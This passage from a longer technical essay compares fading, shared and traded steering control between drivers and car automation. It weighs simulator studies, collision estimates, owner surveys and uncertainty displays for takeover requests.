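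On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry struck it and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died. The reports list each car's speed as zero and its driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged.

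Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell from these reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla had the crash descriptions redacted as confidential business information, along with the software version and the field that would show whether the system was operating where it was meant to. The system might have stopped the car because the driver was unresponsive, or braked for an obstacle that was not there. The driver might have stopped the car, or something else might have failed. The crashes are therefore evidence about the danger of being stationary on a motorway, but not about how often a fallback leaves a car there.

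A lorry travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) needs 142 metres to avoid hitting a stationary car if its driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry covers 58 metres during the reaction and 84 metres while braking. If the car ahead is still moving at 15 metres per second, the lorry only has to slow to that speed, and a gap of about 48 metres is enough. A car that can still steer is therefore usually safer slowing down and continuing to a hard shoulder or an exit than stopping in its lane.

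Continuing to drive requires more working equipment than stopping does. The car has to detect traffic in the next lane and whether there is a shoulder, and the sensor it needs may be the one that has just failed. A designer may have to choose between a manoeuvre that nearly always succeeds but ends in a dangerous place and one that ends in a safer place but succeeds less often. The better choice depends on the traffic, and at 3 a.m. other drivers may not expect a stationary car.

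### Steering that fades over three seconds

Fading reduces the machine's authority smoothly, which avoids intermediate modes. The example of the 500-metre bend, where a driver had one second to respond after an abrupt cut-out, shows how much this helps.

Following that bend at 30 metres per second takes a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s². If the steering fades evenly over three seconds and the driver does nothing, then after t seconds the car is missing t/3 of that acceleration, or 0.6t m/s². Adding this up over time gives the speed at which the car moves outwards and the distance it has drifted:

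sideways speed = 0.3t² metres per second

y = 0.1t³ metres

More generally, y = v²t³ / 6RT, where T is the length of the fade. The formulas hold until the fade ends.

| | Steering cuts out | Steering fades over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drift reaches 0.2 m, when the driver can notice it | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Drift reaches 0.9 m, at the line | 1.0 second | 2.1 seconds |
| Time left after the drift is noticeable | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

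The fade doubles the time before the car crosses the line, but most of the extra time passes before the driver could see any sign of a problem. If the system does not announce the fade, the driver gains only about 0.3 seconds in which they could notice that something is wrong. The automation is still supplying almost a third of the steering when the car crosses the line, so a display that showed it as active would be accurate.

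With a chime at the start of the fade, the driver can use all 2.1 seconds. The correction is also much gentler if the driver takes over early. A driver who takes over all the steering after 1.5 seconds has to corner only 1.2 times as hard as the bend requires, whereas after an abrupt cut-out the car would already be more than a metre over the line. At 1.8 seconds the driver has to corner 1.8 times as hard as the bend requires, and at 2.0 seconds five times as hard. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. That would still be slightly too long, but the car would be only about 0.2 metres over the line instead of 3.7.

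Making the fade longer helps only a little, because the time to the line grows with the cube root of T. A six-second fade gives the driver 2.6 seconds, compared with 2.1 for a three-second fade. If the system instead sounds the chime, keeps steering fully for three seconds and then fades over another three, the driver has 5.1 seconds. Each second of full steering before the fade adds a full second, whereas adding a second to the original fade gains only about 0.2. On a bend, a designer with a few seconds of reliable steering left should therefore use most of them for full steering and fade only at the end, to make the handover less abrupt.

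Fading helps only if the machine can still steer correctly. If the lane paint has disappeared, the system has to fade a command that it calculated from a map, the car ahead or the last lines it detected, and that command may be wrong.

### Letting the driver's steering set the pace

A fade that runs on a fixed schedule removes support whether or not the driver is ready. In *Control authority transfer method for automated-to-manual driving via a shared authority mode*, Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) had the machine and the driver both apply force to the steering wheel, and used the driver's force to adjust how control passes between them. In principle, the machine keeps helping a driver who has not yet begun to steer.

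Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, developed this idea further and tested it against a clock-based fade. Their system uses a camera to judge whether the driver is paying attention, and estimates how stiff the driver's arms are from the way the wheel moves. From these it sets the largest share of the steering that the driver may have, starting at 30% and rising through 60% to 90% or 100%. A force on the wheel first guides the driver towards the right angle and later makes only small corrections. The automation adds whatever is missing, directly at the road wheels:

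automation's share = steering needed − driver's share − guiding force

The total steering therefore always matches what the road requires, so the car should stay in its lane even if the driver does nothing. The system hands over completely only after the driver has supplied at least 90% of the steering for 1.5 seconds.

The researchers tested the adaptive system with 26 people in a real car on a closed track. The participants read news on a phone until a beep and a message asked them to take over, either on a bend or during a lane change. For comparison, the automation's steering force faded at a fixed rate of 2.5 newton-metres per second once the driver's hands were on the wheel. On the bend, drivers took an average of 8.0 seconds to reach stable control with the fixed fade and 4.4 seconds with the adaptive system. The figures for the lane change were almost the same, and the adaptive system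 also made steering more consistent.

That is a large difference, but the measure favours the adaptive system. Lv and colleagues counted a takeover as complete when the driver had supplied 90% to 100% of the required steering for 1.5 seconds, the condition their controller was built to produce. They did not test an abrupt handover, so the experiment cannot show whether a fixed fade is any better than switching off. The car was travelling at only 10 metres per second, on a bend that required less than a third of the cornering in the example above, and the tests included no emergencies.

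The method also fails on straight roads, where so little steering is needed that the system cannot calculate the driver's share of it. Lv and colleagues suggest that the system could instead check that the driver is holding the wheel steady near its centre. But a driver resting their hands on the wheel while looking elsewhere would pass that check.

### Mixed results in emergencies

An intermediate step can also be a fixed division of control. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested 32 people in a driving simulator. After a takeover request, the car either handed over completely or gave the driver half the control of the steering and pedals. The automation supplied the other half by following an experienced driver's recorded inputs. The share stayed at 50% until the danger had passed, so the study tested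 an intermediate mode, not a fade.

In each case the car ahead braked as hard as it could, one second after the request in the ordinary condition and at the same moment as the request in the urgent condition. The researchers measured how close each driver came to a crash by the shortest time to collision at the current speeds. This time was longer on average with shared control in both conditions. However, two other measures, of how long and how severely drivers stayed too close, showed no significant improvement.

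Drivers generally braked later with shared control, perhaps because they expected the car to help. In urgent cases the results also varied more between drivers, and several people crashed while sharing control. Giving the driver a fixed half share of control may be part of the problem, because if the driver presses the brake fully and the automation does not brake, the car applies only half the braking the driver asked for. Drivers may not know this even when they know the car is in shared mode.

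When Zhou and colleagues compared each driver's urgent takeovers, 26 of the 32 drivers did clearly better with shared control, five did about the same, and one did clearly worse. They attribute the poor results to mental overload and recommend training. The driver who did clearly worse reported a much higher workload, but one driver is too little evidence to establish the cause.

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Driving Systems*. In their simulator, 23 people rode in an automated car at 80 km/h. As a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 metres, or about 4.5 seconds, ahead, the car signalled the driver to take over. In half the trials, the steering wheel also pulled gently towards the path around the boxes. Before the signal, participants had either nothing to do or one of three distracting tasks.

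| Task before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Naming the colours of words on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Picking screws out of a bag of balls | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The reduction was statistically significant for all three distracting tasks, but the researchers did not report it as significant for drivers with no task. Undistracted drivers began to steer sooner and overrode the guidance, whereas distracted drivers gave it more time to steer the car around the boxes.

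The guidance may therefore have worked more by avoiding the obstacle than by helping people to take over. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance began the manoeuvre sooner than the drivers did. They measured reaction time up to the point when the wheel had turned two degrees, whether the driver or the guidance had turned it, so the measure cannot separate the driver's steering from the guidance's. They also cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers avoided a sudden obstacle most successfully when they had no control over the car.

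Guidance during a handover is most useful when the car has a plausible path that may be wrong, and a driver who can see the road needs to be able to overrule it. If the car has a reliable path around the boxes, it could steer past them before asking the driver to take over, and if it has no path, it cannot guide the driver at all.

None of these three experiments measured how drivers believed control was divided. Lv and colleagues asked whether the adaptive handover felt different and pleasant, and Zhou and colleagues asked about workload.

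## Blending human and machine inputs

*Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy* used 30 drivers to test temporary shared control during a takeover. The driver and the machine can also share the steering for the whole journey. This removes much of the handover, because the driver is already steering if the machine fails. But the driver has to judge how much of the steering is their own, and how well they can do so depends on how the car combines the two inputs.

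### An average that hits the obstacle

The simplest way to combine two commands is to take a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)a

Here h is the human's command, a is the machine's, and u is the command that reaches the wheels. The human share α lies between 0 and 1. This is the steering formula from the first section with both switches on and weights that add up to 1. Engineers call the method blending or input mixing.

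Blending works well when the two commands are similar. If the driver's steering is a little shaky and the machine's is steady, the average is smoother than the driver's alone. Blending fails when there are two good ways of doing something and the driver and the machine choose different ones.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres ahead, which it will reach in two seconds. It has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. The driver steers left with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², which alone would move the car 3 metres in that time. The machine steers right equally hard. By the time the car reaches the obstacle, it has moved to the left by

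y = 3 × (2α − 1) metres

| Driver's share | Position at the obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 m to the left | Misses |
| 90% | 2.4 m to the left | Misses |
| 75% | 1.5 m to the left | Hits |
| 50% | Straight ahead | Hits |
| 25% | 1.5 m to the right | Hits |
| 0% | 3.0 m to the right | Misses |

The driver and the machine steer around opposite sides of the obstacle, and either alone would miss it by a metre. Blending their commands causes a collision if the driver's share is anywhere between one sixth and five sixths. Averaging works reliably only if every command between two good ones is also good, which is not true here because the obstacle lies between the two paths.

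A crash can also happen if the machine has not detected the obstacle and holds its lane. Then a is 0, and an equal split halves the driver's swerve to 1.5 metres. To get round the obstacle, the driver would have to steer a third harder than expected, or more than twice as hard if the machine steers right. A driver who doesn't know how the inputs are split cannot work this out in two seconds. If the machine steers right, the driver has turned the wheel left and the car is going straight on, which could just as well mean ice on the road or broken steering.

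### Two parties pushing on one wheel

De Winter and colleagues distinguish blending from haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor both apply force to a steering wheel that stays coupled to the road wheels. Some lane-keeping assistance already works like this. The driver can feel the motor's push and either follow or resist it.

A simple model shows what changes. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the machine's target angle θ_a, with stiffness k_a. The driver's arms act like another spring, which pulls towards the driver's target θ_h with stiffness k_h. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to centre the wheel, it settles at the angle θ where the two pulls balance:

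k_h(θ_h − θ) + k_a(θ_a − θ) = 0

θ = αθ_h + (1 − α)θ_a, where α = k_h / (k_h + k_a)

The result is still a weighted average, so if the driver and the automation are equally stiff and steer in opposite directions, the wheel stays straight. But the driver now sets α from moment to moment by tightening or relaxing their arms. They also feel the disagreement as a force, and the wheel's angle is the one the car uses.

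How easily the driver can override the automation depends on k_a. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study that used about 6 newton-metres per radian for weak guidance and 18 for strong. Suppose the driver wants to hold the wheel 30 degrees to the left while the automation's target is 30 degrees to the right. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, the driver must push at the rim with about 40 newtons against the weak guidance and nearly 110 against the strong, including the simulator's self-centring force. The UN rules for Level 2 cars allow at most 50 newtons.

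According to *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), drivers can always overrule guidance of this kind, but they may have to steer against it in an emergency if the system keeps the car in the centre of the lane. They may also disagree with it in ordinary driving, for example about which lane to be in. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) proposes a way for the system to judge whether it or the driver holds the initiative and whether their intentions match, so that designers can tune the guidance accordingly.

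The stiffness could also change automatically. In simulations described in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yields when the driver's steering is enough to avoid an obstacle and otherwise avoids the obstacle itself. This would break the deadlock in the example, but the same push on the wheel would then have different effects at different times, which is how many mode errors begin.

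### Whether drivers can feel the mode

David Abbink and Joost de Winter, both at Delft University of Technology, disagree about whether cars should share control with the driver or trade it. They debated this in front of students for about ten years, with Bastiaan Petermeijer adding nuance, before de Winter and colleagues published the debate in 2022.

Abbink blames the problems of automation, such as lost mode awareness, fading skills and over-reliance, on the decision to trade control. He argues that if the same software pushed on the wheel while the driver steered, instead of turning it alone, the driver would always feel what it was doing and would learn its limits. The driver's corrections wouldn't switch it off, so a driver could not cancel the steering by accident, as NHTSA believes happened in the 111 Tesla crashes. Pilots can cope with traded control because airlines select and train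 them, they work in pairs and they usually have more time, but drivers have none of these advantages. Abbink would trade control only when the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility for it.

His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

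De Winter doesn't dispute the result, but he questions how often a complete sensor failure will coincide with the start of a bend and a driver who misunderstands their job. His objection is weakened by the fact that partial failures matter too. A camera can mistake a seam of tar for a lane line without any sensor breaking, and lane markings are probably hardest to follow where the road bends. A better objection is that the study does not isolate the effect of the guiding force. Drivers who share the steering have their hands on the wheel, and Hussain and colleagues found that this alone made drivers begin steering nearly five seconds sooner after a silent failure.

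De Winter also argues that sharing control can itself cause mode confusion, because the guiding force may be too small to feel when the driver is close to the machine's path or is holding the wheel lightly. In the spring model, the machine's force is proportional to the difference between its target angle and the wheel's actual angle, so a driver who holds the wheel at the target angle feels nothing, just as they would if the system were off. With Bhardwaj and colleagues' weak setting, a disagreement of one degree produces about half a newton at the rim, roughly the weight of an egg.

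A force on the wheel therefore indicates disagreement, and its absence has two possible meanings. De Winter points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which guides the wheel in this way, still needs status lights and warnings to keep the driver's hands on it. Abbink's claim that continuous force gives drivers mode awareness is too strong. The confusion may do less harm, however, because a driver who is wrong about the mode but steering well is in much less danger than one who is not steering. The danger grows if drivers come to rely on the guidance to do part of the steering in bends.

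The evidence from routine driving is mixed. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, haptic guidance reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane only slightly, from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers also went faster with the guidance, averaging 113 km/h instead of 106. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the guidance above a certain speed. In another study, of systems in cars already on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Drivers who dislike the force can switch it off and drive manually.

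Abbink answers that the purpose of sharing control is to have the driver ready when the automation fails, and that better lane-keeping is only a side benefit. On that view, a test in which nothing goes wrong cannot settle the argument either way.

### Ten, 55 and 228 collisions

To compare the arrangements when things do go wrong, de Winter used a study by Bhardwaj and colleagues. In it, 48 drivers aged 20 to 30 drove in a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or a vehicle came onto the road and stopped in the driver's lane about one second ahead. The automation then switched on and steered left around it. For one group of 16 drivers, the steering wheel was decoupled, so turning it had no effect on the car. The other two groups could steer against strong or weak guidance.

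Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly. In the last trial, the automation failed without warning. For half the drivers it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic although there was no obstacle.

| | Decoupled wheel | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation works | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
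| Automation ignores an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, the drivers interfered with it, and they crashed more often the weaker the guidance was. When it swerved for no reason, weak guidance was by far the safest. Some drivers with strong guidance said they had recognised the false swerve but could not overpower the wheel in time. When the automation ignored an obstacle, the differences between guidance strengths were not statistically significant.

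De Winter then supposed that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and swerves into traffic in the other 1%. For the decoupled wheel, that gives 990 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies. Strong guidance gives 55 and weak guidance 228.

The 99% looks like the doubtful part of this estimate, but the ranking hardly depends on it:

| Share of cases in which the automation swerves wrongly | Decoupled wheel | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
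|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 10% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 25% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 30% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

De Winter says that full automation would still perform better if it were right only 75% of the time. That is true, but the margin is four collisions in 1,000, and the order reverses once automation is wrong about 27% of the time. If the faults are ignored obstacles instead of false swerves, strong guidance overtakes the decoupled wheel sooner, at a fault rate of about 16%. These crossing points are rough because each of the failure rates is based on only eight drivers.

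The assumption that false swerves are a percentage of emergencies matters more, and it is wrong, because the false swerves in the experiment happened when there was no obstacle. They belong to ordinary driving, which has far more opportunities for false alarms than for real ones, so it makes more sense to count them separately. For every 1,000 real emergencies that the automation handles correctly, the three arrangements produce 0, 47 and 227 collisions. Each false swerve adds an average of 1, 0.88 and 0.38 collisions, respectively. On these figures, the decoupled wheel leads to more collisions than weak guidance once there are more than about 360 false swerves per 1,000 real emergencies.

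If a car meets an emergency of this kind once every 200,000 kilometres, the decoupled system would have to swerve falsely less than once every 550,000 kilometres to do better than weak guidance. A good system might manage that, but its success rate in emergencies doesn't show whether it does. The experiment also put the decoupled wheel at a disadvantage, because a false swerve always met an oncoming vehicle, while on a real road the other lane would often be empty.

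Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only in the last second, when no driver could respond in time. De Winter accused him of excluding the cases that count against him, but the experiment's design supports Abbink on this point. Between obstacles the automation was off and participants drove by hand, so they had no steady force to learn from before the wheel suddenly pushed to the left. The researchers had told them that the automation would always switch on and help, yet drivers given weak guidance crashed in nearly a quarter of the cases in which the automation worked.

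The 228 collisions are therefore good evidence against sharing the wheel during a last-second swerve, but they provide little evidence about sharing it for the hour beforehand. A car could guide the wheel gently in normal driving and take over completely when a crash is a second away, though de Winter and colleagues note that this combination needs more research on how to settle disagreements and on the risk of injury. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the guidance strong only when the automation is confident.

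### How much time there is to hand over

Petermeijer thinks both his colleagues picked the results that suited their arguments. Abbink left out that imperfect automation is a nuisance under shared control too, and there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps people mentally involved. After a few months, a driver might hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter used the large share of crashes that involve human error to argue for automation. Petermeijer calls this a fallacy, because the law makes drivers responsible for the car, so a vehicle that works as designed cannot get the blame.

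He and his colleagues had compared the two arrangements on a test track, in work still unpublished at the time of the debate. The same control algorithm guided the car along a path that passed close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under haptic shared control, they could steer further away without switching it off, but the wheel pushed back. Drivers preferred shared control. The automation's error was mild and easy to see, so the comparison is much more informative about how annoying each arrangement is than about how dangerous it is.

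Petermeijer argues that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the environment is. In a simple environment, such as a motorway, the automation can predict its limits and alert the driver early. This gives the driver plenty of time, so traded control works well. In a more complex environment, the automation reaches its limits with little notice, so the driver should already be steering. In the most complex, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control has to give way to manual driving. He and his co-authors illustrate this with three curves of performance against complexity, which they describe as hypothetical. They expect the range for traded control to widen as the technology improves.

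A sensible rule is that the car can trade control only if it can reliably give the driver ten seconds' notice. Otherwise, the driver should keep steering. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system followed this rule by working only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h, where it could give that much notice.

Complexity is a less reliable guide, because automation can fail silently even on a simple road. A quiet motorway has no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic, but if the lane paint is worn, the time budget may be two seconds. It matters more whether the automation will detect its own limit, which a driver cannot judge from how easy the road looks. For city driving, Petermeijer also mentions trading control while requiring the driver to keep their hands near the wheel, an alternative that deserves more attention. If having hands on the wheel explains most of the advantage in studies like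 Flemisch's, this approach would provide most of that advantage without any opposing forces.

### Silent failures while overtaking

The debate ended with a call for experiments that use the same automation under both arrangements. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, including Abbink, 2026) reports one, run in a driving simulator at Delft. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. They had to keep overtaking slower vehicles on a road with oncoming traffic.

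In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them. Each participant did four such drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control. With traded control, a torque of more than 0.2 newton-metres from the driver cut the automation's authority to zero. Once the driver had applied less torque than that for over a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

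Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist and needed less force to steer. The two arrangements did not differ detectably in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed their steering, or how much the driver's force and the machine's opposed each other. The last result is surprising because constant opposing forces are the usual complaint about shared control.

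The large difference in reaction time calls for some caution. Under shared control, the researchers timed the reaction up to when the driver's force conflicted with the machine's, so a driver already resisting the wheel could count as having reacted almost immediately. Under traded control, they timed it up to when authority passed to the driver. Time to collision avoids this problem because it depends only on where the vehicles were, but the difference on that measure was only about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03), and it was one of eight comparisons. George and colleagues do not report how many drivers hit the motorcyclist.

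The traded version was also fairly poor, as the researchers acknowledge. It had no takeover request or sound, and it resumed steering without a command from the driver. If a driver swerved away from the motorcyclist and then relaxed, the automation could be steering again about a second later, a mode change at a very bad moment. Several participants described having to readjust after abrupt changes of control. A traded system that stayed off until the driver pressed a button might have done better.

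Participants also expected failures, because they had been told that the automation was unfinished and could cause collisions, and it failed in all eight drives. The study therefore cannot test whether sharing control prevents the complacency that builds up when automation works for months. It does show that alert drivers can correct a silent failure through a shared wheel, probably with somewhat more room to spare.

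After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the car and how much control they felt they had. Both ratings tended to be higher for shared control, in an analysis the researchers call exploratory. But drivers felt more in control on drives when they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in charge than an early, small one. Drivers' ratings of how much control they felt are a poor substitute for asking them directly about the mode.

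### What owners think their cars do

Drivers of ordinary cars already use both arrangements, often without knowing which one they have. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 US owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. The owners regularly used partial driving automation and were split about equally among Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors (GM) vehicles. At the time, lane centring stayed on in the Ford and Nissan systems while the driver steered within the lane, but switched off in the Tesla and GM systems. The GM system could resume by itself, but only after the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane.

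The researchers showed the owners a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners in every group thought it would stay on. Only a small minority in any group thought it would switch off completely, which was the right answer for Tesla owners.

The survey suggests that switching off did not prevent mode confusion, although some people defend it for that purpose. A Tesla owner who moved over to give a lorry more room would probably have believed that lane centring was still on and expected the car to follow the next bend. This fits with the Delft survey, in which nearly everyone knew that turning the wheel gives the driver control of the steering. People can know that they are in control while they turn the wheel and still expect the car to steer itself when they stop.

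Owners were also unsure about taking their hands off the wheel. The Ford and GM systems allowed hands-free driving on certain roads, yet 46% of Ford owners and 59% of GM owners thought their system was not designed for long periods of hands-free driving. Tesla's system required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners thought they could let go for 30 seconds or more.

Mueller and colleagues then showed three scenes filmed from a car with the system switched on. The road was clear in the first scene. In the second, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was very close to the lane line, and in the third, the trailer had been swerving in and out of its lane. The figures below compare owners of systems that stay on with owners of systems that switch off, after adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free or for what they would do without the system.

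| Scene | Would have no hands on the wheel | Would steer to one side of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | No significant difference | 36% more likely |
| Trailer close to the line | 40% less likely | 26% more likely |
| Trailer swerving | 48% less likely | 29% more likely |

Few people in any group said they would keep their hands off the wheel, so the reductions of 40% and 48% are small in absolute terms. In the scene with the swerving trailer, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners said they would, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. The estimates are also imprecise. The true reduction could plausibly be from 9% to 61% in the second scene and from 22% to 67% in the third.

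The owners answered questions about a video, and they were watching the trailer in it because a researcher had asked them to. On the road, a driver first has to notice the trailer, and drivers who don't are most at risk. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey didn't measure where the owners put their hands or how fast they responded, so it cannot show that any design prevents crashes.

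The survey also can't show that the design caused the difference in answers. People choose their cars, and those who bought a Nissan may already have been more cautious. Adjusting for their usual habits removes only part of this problem. The owners' beliefs probably don't explain the difference, because most people in all four groups believed the same thing about what happens when they steer. If the design did matter, it probably did so by changing drivers' habits. Drivers may keep making small corrections if the system stays on, but learn to leave the wheel alone if it switches off each time. NHTSA had the same concern about Autopilot, and the survey is consistent with it.

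Mueller and colleagues conclude that lane centring should stay on while the driver steers, because most people already expect it to. Making systems match this expectation is easier than correcting it in every owner. But some systems that stay on resist the driver so hard that people complain of fighting the car. Some manufacturers have responded by making the resistance strong at first and then reducing it quickly as the driver keeps turning.

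Abbink's proposal requires drivers to steer all the time, which is more than tolerating an occasional correction. Only 13% to 18% of owners in each group said they preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle things. There is also very little steering to share on a long straight road.

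## Announcing falling confidence

Most owners say they would rather let the car do the steering than share it. Designers can accept that preference and still help the driver prepare to take over, by leaving the automation in full control but having it show when its performance is getting worse. In the car with lane centring, a bar on the dashboard might shrink as the lane paint wears thin. A driver who sees the bar shrink can take the wheel before the lines disappear.

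That bar is a continuous uncertainty display, which is always visible and shows the machine's current estimate of how well it is working. A graded alarm has a few levels of increasing strength, such as a yellow icon followed by a chime. An early warning indicates that a takeover request is likely, while the car can still drive normally.

None of these signals indicates the mode, which is the same whether the car is following freshly painted lane markings or is about to lose track of the lane.

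### Knowing when to doubt the machine

Some of the early evidence came from experiments with pilots on aircraft icing. Ice on the wings or tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, and after a tail stall, the pilot pulls back on the controls. An aid that identifies the wrong problem can therefore do more harm than no aid.

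*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a study of 27 pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine had a display of the actions to take. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the display of actions hurt performance more.

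Telling pilots how reliable the aid is overall doesn't solve this. Suppose an aid chooses between two responses and is right 80% of the time. A pilot who knows only that figure should always follow the aid, and will be wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose the aid's confidence level is high in three quarters of cases, and it is right in 95% of those. In the rest its confidence level is low, and it is right in only 35%. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but a pilot who can see the confidence level can follow the aid when it is high and do the opposite when it is low, and will then be right 87.5% of the time.

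McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, perhaps because the display reminded them that the network might be wrong.

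These pilots met ice far more often than they would in normal flying, so they had more practice with the display than usual. They also had to choose an action in any case, whereas a driver who is reading a phone must first notice that there is something to decide.

### What drivers did with the signal

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed a display that combined the gap to the car ahead in seconds, the time to collision, and how fast the gap was changing into one picture. They tested it in a simulator with two kinds of failure. In traffic, the car ahead braked harder than the cruise control could, and in rain, the sensor failed.

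The clearest benefits came in traffic. Drivers with the display tended to switch off the cruise control before it reached its limit. When it did reach its limit, they braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. The display has an advantage over a plain confidence bar, because a driver who sees the gap closing can judge the danger without relying on the machine's estimate of its own reliability. But the display depends on the car's own sensor, so it will be wrong whenever the sensor is.

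Other researchers displayed the automation's uncertainty to drivers more directly. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people do other tasks in a simulated automated car and showed some of them a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, the drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), tested 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group saw a row of seven bars showing the car's ability to drive itself. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent less time looking at the road.

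That combination is ideal if the bars are right. The drivers seem to have watched the bars partly in place of the road, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on an alarm instead of checking the ship's position independently. If the car follows a seam of tar with high confidence, the bars stay full and give the driver a reason not to look up.

Beller and colleagues found that drivers trusted the automation more with the symbol, while Helldin and colleagues found that drivers trusted it less with the bars. Both teams considered their result an improvement, and both could be right, because trust should rise if it was too low and fall if it was too high. But to show that trust became better calibrated, researchers need to compare it with how well the automation performs. McGuirl and Sarter made this comparison and found that pilots who saw the updated confidence estimated the aid's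 accuracy more precisely.

Drivers who understand the automation better don't always drive better. In the conference paper *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, Heesen and Baumann (2013) reported that drivers understood the system better with uncertainty information than with conventional alarms. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) followed 40 people through several simulator drives over three weeks. Some had an ordinary visual display, while others had an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits, along with sounds and signals through the steering wheel. The second group learned more about the automation but didn't necessarily drive better when it cut out, and the effects on attention and mode awareness varied with the situation.

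This experiment can't separate the effect of the indicator from the effects of the sounds and steering-wheel signals, because the same people had all of them. Participants also had to have a positive attitude to automation. Still, the experiment lasted three weeks, much longer than most such studies, and its result suggests that questionnaires about the system are not a substitute for measuring what people do.

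### How early a warning can come

Monsaingeon and colleagues based part of their indicator on information that many cars already have. Lane centring works only up to a certain sideways acceleration, which is v²/R for a car at speed v on a bend of radius R. With a map, the car can calculate this before it reaches the bend. Suppose the limit is 1.5 m/s² and the car is travelling at 30 m/s towards the bend from the earlier example, whose 500-metre radius requires 1.8 m/s². If the map shows the bend 300 metres ahead, the driver can have ten seconds' notice, compared with one second for a driver who learns of the limit only when the steering cuts out in the bend.

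Maps don't help as much with fog or worn paint, which the experiment also included. The car may detect these only when it reaches them, in which case its warning gives the driver little notice.

Two recent experiments examine what happens once the takeover request begins. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the driver's seat reclined to 45 degrees and a voice announced whether sleeping was allowed. To hand over control, the car raised the seat, showed a red steering-wheel symbol and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. Then the car sounded a constant alarm and came to a stop.

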